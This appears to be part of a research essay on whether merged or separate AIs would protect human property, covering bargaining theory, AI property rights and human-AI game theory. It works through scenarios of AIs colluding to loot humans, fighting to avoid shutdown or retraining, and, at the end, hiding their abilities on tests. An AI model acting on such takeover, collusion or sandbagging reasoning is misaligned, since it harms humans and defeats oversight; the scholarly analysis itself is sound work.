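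If they stay separate, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying its guess, which is more than 2, so both try. If they merge into a successor that averages their beliefs, it gives each guess a probability of about 0.45. It then expects 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 from trying either one, which is less than 2, so it tries neither. Both AIs can foresee this, and each expects to lose 0.7 by merging, so both refuse.

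Dai's example is one case of a broader impossibility. Peitler and Schlag cite Philippe Mongin's proofs from the 1990s that a group whose members differ in both beliefs and tastes generally cannot maximize expected utility with a single set of beliefs and also respect every unanimous preference. Some economists respond by relaxing the unanimity requirement. Greaves mentions an argument for deferring to people's tastes but not to their beliefs about facts. An outside adviser might well tell the two AIs that at least one of them is badly overconfident, since at most one guess can be right. But the AIs hold those beliefs, and a voluntary merger needs their consent.

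Merging may be even harder if an AI's beliefs and goals are not separate. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes each agent by the probabilities it gives to outcomes, and treats an outcome as better for an agent the more probable the agent thinks it is. Suppose one agent gives the first of two possible outcomes a probability of 90% and another gives it 60%. If they pool their views and arrive at 75%, the agent that gave 60% gains and the agent that gave 90% loses. With only two outcomes, no way of weighting their views makes one agent better off without making the other worse off.

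### Priority for the better predictor

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, found what a jointly built machine has to do to be Pareto-efficient when its builders have different beliefs. He developed the result with Russell in Critch and Russell (2017), *Servant of Many Masters*. At every step, the machine has to choose the action that maximizes

w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂

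Here w₁ is the first party's starting weight. P₁ is the probability that this party's original beliefs assign to everything the machine has observed so far, given the machine's actions. E₁ is the utility the party would expect from the action after updating its own beliefs on those observations. The other three terms are defined the same way for the second party.

The machine uses Alice's beliefs to evaluate Alice's interests and Bob's beliefs to evaluate Bob's, rather than averaging their beliefs. Over time, it gives more priority to whichever of them better predicted the machine's observations.

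Critch and Russell illustrate this with a cake. Alice and Bob each get a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, though neither cares about the color. A robot will see the cake and divide it. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the color, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this second policy.

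Suppose that they start with equal weights and the robot sees a red cake.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability given to red | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Weight × probability | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Weight after, rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

With the new weights, giving Alice the whole cake is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27, halving it is worth 20, and giving it all to Bob is worth 3, so Alice gets the cake. A robot with fixed weights would divide the cake the same way whatever the color. It would halve the cake if Alice's weight were between one third and two thirds, and give it all to the person with the larger weight if hers were outside that range.

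The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, but here the evidence changes how much each person's interests count. Critch compares this to settling bets. If the parties could still agree on a bet that the machine can settle, the machine's policy is not yet Pareto-efficient.

This rule also solves the problem of the safe, if the successor would use whatever it wins from a guess for the goal of the AI that made the guess. Judged by each AI's own beliefs, trying both guesses is worth 0.5 × 2.7 + 0.5 × 2.7 = 2.7 and trying neither is worth 2, so the successor tries both, as the separate AIs would have done. The rule doesn't help with the paperclips and staples, where the AIs agree about the odds. If two parties share all their beliefs, their weights never change and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

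A small advantage in prediction can build up. If A gives a probability of 0.6 to each of ten events that then happen, and B gives each of them 0.5, A's weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.86. B accepted these terms because it expected to gain from them. Critch and Russell warn that such a contract works only if the parties still honor it after the implicit bets are settled. Bob would like to cancel once he sees a red cake, but an AI that has handed its resources to a successor and shut down can't cancel.

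The theorem also assumes that each party knows what the other believes and has already learned all it wants to from the disagreement. If Bob has looked into the cake box and Alice hasn't, she should take his opinion as evidence and not bet against it. Critch suggests she might trade some of her weight for his information, but he leaves the terms for future work. Two AIs that share all their data may have little left to bet on, in which case Harsanyi's fixed weights would be a good enough approximation.

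### Private information

Nash assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's preferences. When they don't, some good deals fail, as Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 for a buyer and a seller who each know only what the item is worth to themselves. If neither can be sure in advance that a sale would benefit both, no voluntary procedure can guarantee a sale whenever one would benefit both, unless an outsider subsidizes it. For example, suppose each one's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1. Under the best possible procedure, they trade only when the buyer's value is at least 25 cents higher than the seller's, so a seller who values the item at 50 cents and a buyer who values it at 60 cents don't trade, even though both would gain.

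A merger is a similar exchange, in which each AI gives up its resources for a weight in the successor's goal. Critch points out that a party may exaggerate what it could get without a deal or misreport its beliefs. In the steel table, suppose A would get nothing if talks failed but convinces B that it would get 64 tons. A's share then rises from 50 tons to 87. Once B expects such bluffs, it will also doubt true claims, and some mergers that would benefit both will not happen.

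AIs that can read each other's code might avoid much of this. But an AI could rewrite its goal before the other inspects it. If A changes itself so that anything less than 64 tons is worthless to it, it isn't bluffing when it turns down 50. The AIs could agree to use their earlier goals, as shown in their training records, but then each would have to trust the other's records.

Private information also hinders ordinary trade, so it doesn't clearly favor staying separate. AIs that merge face the problem once, rather than with each deal as trading AIs do, but they risk everything they own.

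### What weight humans would get

A merged agent can be Pareto-efficient and still give humans no weight. Critch notes that a machine that serves only one of two players is Pareto-efficient, but says two nations would hardly agree to build one. His theorem doesn't account for what each party could get without a deal.

Peitler and Schlag argue for a more impartial rule, which sets each individual's worst option at 0 and best option at 1, then adds up the results with equal weights. One of their axioms is that it must not matter who holds which preferences. Under this rule, eight billion humans would easily outweigh two AIs, though the AIs could change that by making copies of themselves and counting those too. But AIs that merge for their own gain have no obvious reason to adopt a rule designed for a benevolent planner.

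If the parties bargain, humans get a weight in the merged agent's goal that depends on how they would fare without a deal. In the case Nash analyzed in 1950, neither party can affect the other's well-being without its consent, so humans would never end up with less than they started with. That assumption fails if an AI can take human property by force. Humans whose consent the AIs don't need count in the merged agent's goal only to the extent that some AI's goal already includes them.

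A small weight can still get humans a lot if their wants are modest. Suppose 1% of all resources would give humans everything they want, while an AI wants as much as it can get. Both utilities run from 0 to 1, and the AI's is proportional to its share of resources. With a human weight of 0.02, setting aside 1% for humans adds 0.02 to the weighted sum and subtracts 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098, so the successor does it. With a human weight of 0.005, the same 1% adds 0.005 and subtracts 0.00995, so humans get nothing. The cutoff is just under 0.01. If humans instead wanted ever more resources, as the AI does, even a weight of 0.02 would get them nothing, and the most they could hope for might be a lottery with a 2% chance of everything.

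Critch's rule adds another danger, because AIs will probably predict the future better than humans. Suppose humans start with a weight of 0.02, and the AI gives each of ten events a probability of 0.6 while humans give each 0.5. If all ten happen, the human weight falls to about 0.003, and the successor would stop setting anything aside for humans. Humans could prevent this by adopting the AI's forecasts, since weights don't shift between parties with the same beliefs. They would then have to trust the AI to report its forecasts honestly.

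Humans might instead rely on AIs they can correct, but Dai thinks such AIs could not join some mergers. A weighted sum needs a fixed utility function from each side. Suppose A makes paperclips today but lets its owner change its goal or shut it down, while B makes staples and answers to nobody. B would refuse a merger that let A's owner rewrite the successor's whole goal, because B might lose everything. If nobody could rewrite the goal, A's owner would lose control, and an AI that accepts correction would not merge on those terms without permission.

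They could compromise by letting the owner rewrite only A's part of the sum. The owner could then multiply the numbers in that part by a thousand and control what the successor does, unless the successor converts every new goal back to a standard scale. Shutdown is harder to divide, because switching off the successor also stops staple production. These problems disappear if both AIs answer to the same person, and may be smaller if two owners agree to share control.

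In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai concludes that safety methods meant to keep AIs competitive must also preserve their ability to coordinate with other AIs. An AI with a short, explicit goal is easier to merge with than one that serves people who are still working out what they want, so competition might pressure people to settle on a formula for their values too early.

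Critch and Russell had in mind a different kind of merger, between humans. Two countries that might otherwise race to build powerful military AIs could build one together and agree on its policy first. Humans would then hold all the weights from the start, because the system could not exist without their consent. But the theorem covers only a policy that the owners fix in advance. Critch and Russell leave for future work the case where owners keep some control over the system after building it.

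## Theory of institutions: could law among AIs protect humans?

A merged agent would give humans some weight only if one of the original AIs cared about them or needed their consent. If AIs stay separate, they need some way to keep the peace with each other, and the rules they use might also protect humans who own land and shares.

### Choosing a country for retirement

Hanson made this case in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), a blog post that *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* quotes and disputes. He had asked his students what kind of future robots they wanted, and most wanted weak ones that were stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. Experts he met at a workshop mostly accepted powerful robots but thought it very important that they have the right values. Hanson thought both groups were missing the main issue.

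He compared the choice to emigration. People who had to leave their country would want a new one that paid well for their skills, sold things they liked at low prices, and kept theft and violence in check. They would not look for a country full of short, sickly inhabitants, or choose one by reading surveys of the inhabitants' values. Retirees would care less about the demand for their skills, but they would still want their property to be safe.

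Hanson argued that while robots are not vastly more capable than humans, humans are like emigrants of working age and should want robots to be productive, law-abiding partners. Later, when humans have few skills to offer, they will be like retirees. If robots then use the same law with humans as among themselves, even a modest income should buy a comfortable life in a very rich world. Hanson thought values still mattered, because robots that could vote might overturn the law and unhappy robots might revolt.

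The comparison leaves out that retirees choose among countries that already protect foreigners' savings, and can leave if the law changes. Humans would have only one society of AIs to retire in.

Hanson returned to the subject in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had warned that humans might not survive if a powerful AI was merely indifferent to them. Hanson thought people had three reasons to fear robots, all of which also apply to foreigners. First, humans evolved to fear strangers, but trade, contracts and treaties now keep the peace between people who have little in common. Second, richer neighbors may outbid us for scarce things, such as houses with a sea view, though this matters less if they prefer mountains. Third, foreigners may start wars or steal. Hanson took this last danger seriously, but thought peace between distant peoples depends far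 more on making commitments and monitoring each other than on empathy.

Hanson also mentioned horses, most of which were not worth their upkeep once cars replaced them. Humans, unlike horses, own property, so he expected modest savings to support many descendants as long as property rights stayed secure. He recommended that humans and robots live among each other, so that many alliances would include both, and settle disputes through the same institutions. But he did not explain in any detail why AIs would keep applying those institutions to humans once they could easily stop.

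### Siding with whoever is attacked

Katja Grace, a researcher who writes about AI risk, at first doubted Hanson's claim, because an AI that can use a human's land much better than the human can would seem to gain by taking it if the theft is easy. She later came to think that it was a mistake to generalize from one AI and one human to many of each.

Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants, and everyone suffers from the fighting. Grace describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is being attacked, so that anyone strong enough to rob a neighbor faces a group that is stronger still. The commitment holds as long as the members with most of the group's power keep to it. A majority could always decide to rob a minority, and Grace wondered why this doesn't happen more often.

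Recruiting for such a robbery is dangerous. The organizers have to win over members who hold most of the group's power before anyone reports them, and those they approach risk punishment just for keeping quiet. As the conspiracy grows, others become more likely to notice it and will want to punish it more harshly.

A successful robbery would also leave the winners less safe. They would belong to a smaller group that had just shown it was willing to loot its members. Everyone would then expect others to join the next attempt, which would make it easier to organize. Many who could have joined the first robbery therefore have reason to fear being robbed in the next one.

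Neither of these effects depends on human nature, but Grace recognized that compassion and conformity may also keep people from robbing each other. To separate the effect of law from that of compassion, she considered people whom most others wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals, hated minorities and the dead. She thought they are often treated badly but usually better than they would be without law, though she had not studied the question closely.

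On this account, humans could be almost powerless and still be safe, as long as many AIs held power and found it hard to organize against them. Grace saw more danger in a small number of AIs, because three agents with half the world's power could plan a takeover more easily than millions could.

She also warned that a clear line between humans and AIs would weaken both effects. Recruiting would be less risky, since every AI could guess that the others would side with AIs, and hardly anyone would need to say so. The winners would also have less reason to fear a second round, because looting humans would look like a special case if no equally obvious line divided the AIs. Grace therefore hoped for a great variety of AIs, mixtures of human and AI, and friendships and trade between the groups. She thought it would be terrible to start with separate laws for each group.

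*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) analyzes a similar problem in human politics. Officials respect citizens' rights only if it serves their own interest, and it does so only if citizens can coordinate to police those rights. Weingast notes that citizens in different positions struggle to coordinate this way without help, and AIs and humans would be in very different positions.

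*Against Coercion* proposes a recent version of Grace's mechanism. Each AI would have inalienable ownership of its weights and of the computing power it needs to exist. Humans and AIs would then share an interest in stopping any rogue AI that tried to take over, even if the AIs were only pretending to be loyal. But a lone AI that attacks everyone is the easy case for this kind of law. If most of the AIs turned on humans, the AIs expected to enforce the law would be the ones breaking it.

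### The fear of being next

Assadi places more weight on the second of Grace's effects. *The case for AI property rights* argues that an AI with property of its own would worry about the precedent if AIs robbed humans. Even an AI that felt safe would suffer, because others would work and invest less if they thought they might lose the proceeds, leaving less for it to buy. Assadi thinks this would restrain even an AI that only wanted paperclips. It might prefer to own the whole world, but it could earn wages, invest them and buy paperclips without risking a revolution.

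Salib and Goldstein (2026) also propose property and contract rights for AIs, but unlike Assadi, they assume that AIs will want to buy human labor, and they take AIs' goals as given. Assadi thinks the right to refuse work would also give companies a reason to build AIs with better goals, because a company could recover its training costs only from an AI willing to share its wages.

In AXRP's February 2026 interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan questioned whether this incentive added much, since companies that can train AIs to hand over their wages can presumably also train them not to harm humans. Assadi agreed that property rights would matter much less if such training worked forever, but he expects AIs' values to drift over many generations. Property rights would then protect humans from later AIs that no longer shared the first AIs' values.

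Filan also doubted that AIs would see robbing humans as a precedent for robbing one another. In Assadi's example of the other 49 states robbing Alaska, Alaskans are much like other Americans and do useful work. AIs could decide to rob only those who produce nothing, so productive AIs would have no reason to fear being robbed next.

Assadi answered with three kinds of AI, ranked from A, the weakest, to C, the strongest. Type A AIs may have jobs now, but better AIs will eventually make them obsolete, leaving them in the same position as the humans, with savings and no useful skills. Robbing the unproductive sets a precedent that threatens anyone who may become unproductive. Assadi considered the objection that upgrades might keep AIs from ever becoming obsolete, and asked why humans couldn't be upgraded too. Filan thought upgrades would probably be easier for AIs, because their makers can design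 them to be upgraded.

The fear of obsolescence also depends on what an AI wants to do with its wealth. An AI that plans to live on its savings for centuries has a lot to lose from a precedent for taking property from obsolete AIs, but one that turns its wages into paperclips as soon as it gets them will probably have little that anyone else wants to steal by the time it is obsolete.

The strongest AIs may never expect to become obsolete, but Assadi thinks they could still fear something like a general strike by weaker AIs. Filan imagined a world in which the strongest AIs do 60% of the work and weaker AIs do the rest. If the strongest AIs robbed humans, the weaker ones might demand higher wages or threaten to destroy their own data centers. Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could seize the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves. Assadi replied that small, cheap models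 may always be the best choice for simple, repetitive jobs, so the strongest AIs would end up having to build new ones.

Assadi's argument has to work even if humans do no labor. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives several reasons for a selfish AI far stronger than humans not to take everything. Humans might flee to a rival AI, the AI might want to keep taking part of their output for a long time, or it might have to pay in advance for goods humans had not yet made. These reasons all depend on humans producing something worth having, but Assadi's rentiers may produce nothing.

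The fear of being next also makes the first robbery more dangerous. Filan suggested that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of starting to take human property, and that once one had started, the others would have less reason to hold back. If the chances were independent, the chance of at least one robber would be about 39% with 100 AIs and more than 99% with 1,000. Assadi found this somewhat concerning but thought that AIs might police each other. Having more AIs makes a conspiracy harder to organize, as Grace argued, but also makes it more likely that one will break the rules, so protecting human property depends a lot on whether the others punish the first offense.

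Assadi put the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10% even if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they did not. He worried most about a single AI, or a well-coordinated society of AIs, that quickly outgrew the rest of the economy and no longer needed it.

### When looting pays

In this example with invented numbers, several AIs of equal size own everything except a share h, which belongs to humans. The AIs can take the human share and divide it equally. If they do, each AI faces an added risk q of losing its original holding in a later round of looting.

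With n AIs, each gains h/n and expects to lose q(1 − h)/n. The number of AIs cancels out, so looting pays if

h > q(1 − h)

If humans own 10% of everything, the risk q has to be more than 0.10 / 0.90, or about 11%, to deter the AIs from taking it. If humans own 1%, a q of about 1% is enough. For a given q, humans are therefore safer when they own less, because the AIs have less to gain and more to lose. This fits Assadi's expectation that AIs will end up with most of the world's property without stealing any.

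But q depends on how the AIs understand the first round. q is the chance of a second round multiplied by the chance that a particular AI will be one of its victims. Suppose a second round would hit half of the AIs.

| Society | Chance of a second round | q | Humans own 10% | Humans own 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, AIs and mixtures of the two share companies and courts | 30% | 15% | Looting doesn't pay | Looting doesn't pay |
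| A clear line separates humans from AIs | 4% | 2% | Looting pays | Looting doesn't pay |
| A clear line, and humans have their own courts | 1% | 0.5% | Looting pays | Looting pays |

In the first row, the robbers have no obvious boundary at which to stop. Someone who has robbed a person with an artificial memory might next rob an AI trained to imitate a dead person. In the last row, the AIs have closed the human courts and taken the property registered there, while their own courts carry on as before.

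The example leaves out the cost of fighting and of disrupted trade. When humans own 1%, looting adds only about 1% to each AI's wealth. A strike or a financial panic that cost each AI 2% of its wealth would therefore deter looting even if q were zero. An AI that expected the economy to recover within a week might loot anyway.

In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008) offer a way to see where looting would stop. They study societies where nobody can make binding political promises. In their model, a ruling coalition must be strong enough to defeat any challenger. It must also be self-enforcing, meaning that no group within it could break away and become the new ruling coalition.

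Suppose two AIs have 5 and 4 units of power and humans have 2. The AIs could rob the humans together, but the stronger AI could then rob the weaker one. The weaker AI can foresee this, so it sides with the humans, and all three keep their property. In this case, the fear of being next works as Assadi describes.

Now suppose there are three AIs, with 5, 4 and 3 units, and humans have only half a unit. If the AIs rob the humans, they are still safe from each other. Any two AIs could defeat the third, but the weaker of the two would be the next victim, so it refuses to join the attack. The three AIs therefore form a self-enforcing group without humans, and none needs to fear the precedent of robbing them. If humans still had 2 units, they would be useful as allies, because the two weaker AIs could team up with them against the strongest.

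The fear of being next therefore protects humans only if the AIs would be less safe from each other without humans. Assadi could answer that power shifts over time. The AI with 3 units might expect to become obsolete and fall to half a unit, at which point the AI with 5 could defeat the other two combined. The weakest AI may have good reason to keep a law that protects the weak, but it needs enough power now to make the others keep it.

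### AIs that don't need the law

In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai focuses on Hanson's condition that AIs use the same law among themselves as they use with humans. Merged AIs would not meet this condition, because they would need no law among themselves. Dai concludes that if AIs are likely to be able to merge, trying to protect humans by preserving today's legal institutions is probably futile. He adds that even if many humans survived in comfortable retirement, most of the universe's resources would probably still go to waste by human standards.

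Assadi told Filan that merging "seems stupid" to him. He would rather simulate a possible business partner in a thousand situations to see whether it would cheat him. He was thinking partly of averaging two models' weights, which Dai's argument doesn't require. Assadi's essay gives a better answer in its discussion of "treaty bots", AIs that the parties to an agreement design together to enforce it. One party might hide a back door in the design, and a less capable party might not find it. The same problem could ruin a jointly built successor.

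Even a partial merger could weaken the law. If a million AIs merged into three blocs, the blocs might still need rules for dealing with each other, but a conspiracy would need only two or three members, and none of them would have to trust a stranger.

Soares and Yudkowsky think that humans would be in trouble even if no AIs merged. On the page about the rule of law in *If Anyone Builds It*, they describe two AIs that agree not to touch each other's things without negotiating first. If humans are no threat to either AI, nothing in that agreement requires the AIs to treat most of the Earth as human property. They argue that robbing humans would not give an AI a reputation as a thief among AIs, just as taking a hen's eggs does not give a farmer a reputation as a thief.

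To show why they expect human ownership to end, Soares and Yudkowsky imagine a city founded under laws that put ordinary mice in charge. The mice make all the important decisions by running over a board with the options written on it. They also own most of the property, and the human residents have to obey them and use the property for their benefit. The mice don't understand any of this. Soares and Yudkowsky predict that the humans would end up with almost all the real power. They claim that the arrangement is too far from a stable state to last, but they don't claim to know when the laws would change or what would replace them.

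AIs may not care about the precedent set by robbing humans. People judge strangers largely by their past behavior, so someone who has robbed one neighbor looks dangerous to the others. AIs might be able to inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy, or oversee the construction of a third AI that represented them both. An AI could then confirm that another AI robs only humans. Humans could not take part in these arrangements because they could not tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

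### What defenders can answer

Unlike the mice, Assadi's owners don't have to govern anyone. The city's residents suffer from bad decisions every day and would save a lot of trouble by ignoring the board. AIs that pay rent to humans lose only the rent. If humans own 1% of everything and leave the decisions to AIs, the AIs have much less reason to change the arrangement than the city's residents do. But this answer applies only while the human share is small, and Soares and Yudkowsky describe humans who own nearly everything, as they do now.

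Mice also can't understand an offer. Assadi borrows an example from Grace, who argued that the main reason people don't trade with ants is that they can't communicate with them. Ants could clean the insides of pipes if someone could explain the job and the pay. Humans can understand at least simple contracts with AIs. Assadi compares humans to a man selling ice cream on a beach, who doesn't understand Amazon's corporate structure or software and might not be able to learn it in ten years. Amazon still doesn't take his cart, because both started out under the same property law.

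Amazon is a weak guide to what AIs would do, though, because a government stronger than Amazon protects the seller. If Amazon and a few similar companies ran the courts and the police, the example would be closer to the situation Soares and Yudkowsky worry about.

Filan raised the harder case of pigs, which people kill even though pigs don't want to die and people might hope that stronger AIs will one day spare the weak. Assadi replied that animals don't respect the same rule in return, and that most people have never thought about the example they are setting for AIs, whereas AIs will know from the start that stronger AIs may follow. Filan noted that people who work on AI risk do think about stronger successors, and that most of them, as far as he knows, still eat meat. This is casual evidence about one group, but it suggests that even people who expect more powerful minds may not change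 their behavior to set a precedent.

A defender can also argue that AIs would come to depend on the legal system they share with humans. The city of mice starts with a strange constitution that nobody depends on. In Assadi's scenario, AIs gradually join an existing economy while they still need humans, and build up savings, contracts and companies under its rules. By the time they could do without humans, their property would depend on the same registers and courts as human property. He thinks the danger is greater if a powerful society of AIs forms separately and then meets human society. He also argues that denying AIs property would help divide them from humans, because AIs without rights would have an obvious cause to unite around.

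Shared courts would protect humans less if AIs ran them. Kolt notes that an AI agent that can influence the laws it is subject to can in effect write its own law, for instance by easing cryptocurrency rules that hinder its transactions. Many such agents may also be built on the same model, so a bias in that model could affect legislation, court rulings and enforcement at once.

AIs that controlled the law could take human property through laws that mention neither humans nor AIs. Suppose a human's only income is the $1 million a year that an AI data center pays to rent their land. AIs then vote for a 99% tax on all land rent and spend the revenue on subsidies for computing. The human's income falls to $10,000. AIs that own land pay the same tax but get much of it back through the subsidies, so they have little reason to fear the precedent.

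### Separate AIs that can check each other

If AIs don't merge but can reliably verify each other's intentions, they would still have some use for law. Verification can show that an AI will keep its agreements, but it doesn't settle who owns a mine or what happens when a storm delays a shipment. The AIs might keep existing property records because a new system would reopen arguments over everything they own. If they took humans' property, they would also have to bargain over how to divide it, and if humans' share was small, the AIs might decide that taking it wasn't worth the trouble.

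Verification would make it much less dangerous for AIs to organize against humans. In Grace's account, a conspirator has to approach others without knowing who will report the plot. AIs could instead run a program that commits each of them to join only if enough others do, and reveals nothing if too few agree, so nobody would have to move first. The program could also bind those who join never to loot each other, which would bring q close to zero. Even a human share of 1% might then be worth taking.

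AIs that wanted to protect humans could use the same methods. If an AI with 30% of all power cared about its human customers, it could make a verifiable commitment to fight anyone who robbed them. The other AIs would then have to decide whether taking the humans' share was worth a war with that AI. Acemoglu and colleagues' result would not necessarily hold, because it assumes that nobody can make such commitments. An agreement that leaves humans out and one that includes them could both be stable, and whichever AIs made first might be hard to replace.

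Assadi doubts that verification will become good enough to remove these problems, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves and sharing weights doesn't make an AI's intentions clear. He thinks property rights will continue to constrain AIs as long as they still predict each other's future behavior from past behavior. On this view, humans are safer while AIs' intentions remain hard to check. Research that tries to make AIs safe by revealing their intentions could weaken this protection, because a tool that lets a human check an AI's intentions could let another AI do the same.

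## Game theory: when would AIs keep a bargain with humans?

AIs that could check each other's intentions might rob humans together without much fear of each other. They would still have to decide that they would gain more from robbery than from trade, and humans would have to decide whether to trust any deal the AIs offered.

### The cost of a takeover

Barnett argues that even an AI able to take over the world would have to weigh trying to seize everything against getting very rich within a system of law and trade. A war uses up resources that the AI could have invested, and an AI that loses may lose everything. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who study the economics of AI, also argue that getting rich within the law is better for an AI than seizing power. Barnett adds that humans who are easy to defeat are also not much of a threat, so the AI gains little by defeating them. He once put the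 chance of a catastrophic takeover in the next 50 years at maybe 10%.

Suppose the AIs own 90% of the world's wealth and humans own 10%. If the AIs had a 95% chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of everything, they could expect to end up with 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of today's wealth, so they would do better by keeping the peace. If the war would destroy only 2%, they could expect 93.1%, so they would do better by fighting. If they owned only half of the wealth to begin with, they could expect to gain from either war. On this reasoning, the most dangerous time is when AIs are already strong but humans still own most things.

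One of Barnett's critics replied that the damage from a war may be tiny compared with what an AI could gain. An AI that could build solar collectors all around the sun might not care if a war on Earth set it back 50 years. This depends on how much the AI discounts the future. At a rate of 5% a year, a 50-year delay destroys about 91% of the value of everything it hopes to get, but an AI that doesn't discount at all would lose almost nothing by waiting 50 years out of billions. The gain from war may also be smaller than it looks, because it includes only what the AI could not have gotten peacefully. If the AI expects to get 99.99% of the solar system lawfully, a war can win it only the last 0.01%.

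Another critic worried that an AI could not count on having time to get rich slowly. Humans might soon learn to build AIs that share their goals, so an AI with other goals might have only a few years in which it was strong enough to act. And if AIs came to own 95% of all capital within a few years but had no say in politics, governments might well tax that wealth away. Barnett agreed that this was a real problem and thought it a much better argument for a sudden, violent takeover than the others he had heard. He proposed giving AIs legal rights and building institutions that can adapt to a change in power without collapsing.

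### Contracts in place of conflict

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) uses a formal model to show how such rights could keep the peace. The model has two players, humans and AIs, and each can attack or ignore the other. Attacks by humans include shutting the AIs down, retraining them and taking complete control of them. The payoff numbers are only illustrative.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AIs |
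|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore humans** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side gains by attacking whatever the other does. If the other side holds back, attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000, and if the other side attacks, it brings 1,000 instead of 0. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each. Salib and Goldstein think today's law pushes the two sides into this position. A company owns its AI and may delete it at any time, and the police would help the company if the AI resisted.

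Forbidding AIs to attack would not help, because AIs that already expect deletion have nothing to lose. A right not to be deleted would help only sometimes. Suppose humans keep the AIs alive but make them work, which gives humans 3,500 and the AIs 1,500. The AIs would rather obey than fight for 1,000, and humans would rather exploit them than leave them alone for 3,000. But if a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such arrangement would be possible, because the AIs would still want more than 1,000 to obey, which would leave humans with less than 3,000.

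Contracts can make both sides better off. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. Without a court, whoever performs second can cheat. If a court penalizes cheating, both keep the deal, and in the model each gains 3. Humans and AIs could not use an ordinary contract to promise not to destroy each other, since a side that broke the promise might leave no court to hear the case. But a court can enforce small trades, and the two sides can make many of them. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than it could get by attacking. The AIs also need property rights, because otherwise their owners could take what they had earned.

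Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, saying it would generally just mean more trades were necessary. That is true only at low discount rates. If each trade is worth a fraction d less than the one before, an endless series of trades is worth 3/d, which exceeds 5,000 only if d is less than 0.06%. At a discount rate of 5% a year, daily trades would be worth about 22,000 in total, but monthly trades only about 740. Any risk that the trading will stop has the same effect as a higher discount rate, so an AI that expects humans to replace it next year has little reason to wait for the gains.

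Even when trade is worth more than attacking, both sides may still attack. An AI that expects an attack gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by trading. If peaceful trade is worth 5,001 in total, the AI should trade only if it is more than 99.9% sure that humans won't attack. If trade is worth 10,000, the AI needs to be only about 17% sure. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant rights early, before AIs are dangerous. By doing so, humans would give up the chance to exploit those AIs for free, which would be good evidence that they meant to keep the peace.

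Salib and Goldstein's argument covers only AIs of moderate power. Weaker AIs stay under human control with or without rights. Much stronger ones might need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking, so rights would not change their behavior. Salib and Goldstein concede that a moderately powerful AI might use its rights to accumulate resources until it joined the strongest group. To prevent this, they would ban AIs from improving themselves without human oversight, and perhaps from getting better at the jobs humans still do best. They would also deny AIs a right to copy themselves, because many cooperating copies might no longer have a reason to keep the peace.

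How long AIs remain in this middle range depends partly on whether humans have anything to sell. A lawyer who is better than any accountant at filing tax returns may still hire an accountant, because an hour of her own time is worth more in court. An AI that wants to find prime numbers may pay humans to repair its servers, even if it could do the repairs better, to save its computing time for primes. This works if the AI is short of chips, which humans don't need to survive. But Salib and Goldstein say that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let humans starve.

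Humans might also deter an attack by threatening to destroy things that AIs value. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. This could harm AIs severely but humans only modestly, because humans do most of their ordinary computing on simpler hardware. The system wouldn't need to work every time, as long as the expected loss to AIs was large enough to deter an attack.

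### Why rational parties still fight

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies a standard political science model of war to conflict between humans and AIs with roughly human abilities. War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so in this model, as in the steel example, some peaceful split is better for both sides than fighting. Real countries still go to war, mostly because they disagree about who would win or can't trust each other to keep a deal. Goldstein thinks both problems would be especially bad between humans and AIs.

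Suppose a war would destroy 20% of the resources. If the AIs put their chance of winning at 70% and humans put theirs at 60%, the AIs will want at least 56% of the resources and humans at least 48%. Those shares add up to 104%, so they can't make a deal. Their estimates could conflict because AIs and humans have never fought a war, so neither side has a record to judge by, and an AI's test scores don't show how likely it is to win one. The two sides may also analyze the same information differently. Some humans may never see AIs as more than tools, and so feel certain of winning.

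Mohseni describes one reason humans may stay badly informed about what AIs can do. If humans would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, a highly capable AI gains by doing badly on tests, even if it is well disposed towards humans. When an AI loses little by hiding its abilities and highly capable AIs are not too common, all the highly capable ones hide what they can do. Humans then can't tell from the tests when to stop an AI, and an AI caught hiding its abilities is no more likely to be hostile than other highly capable AIs.

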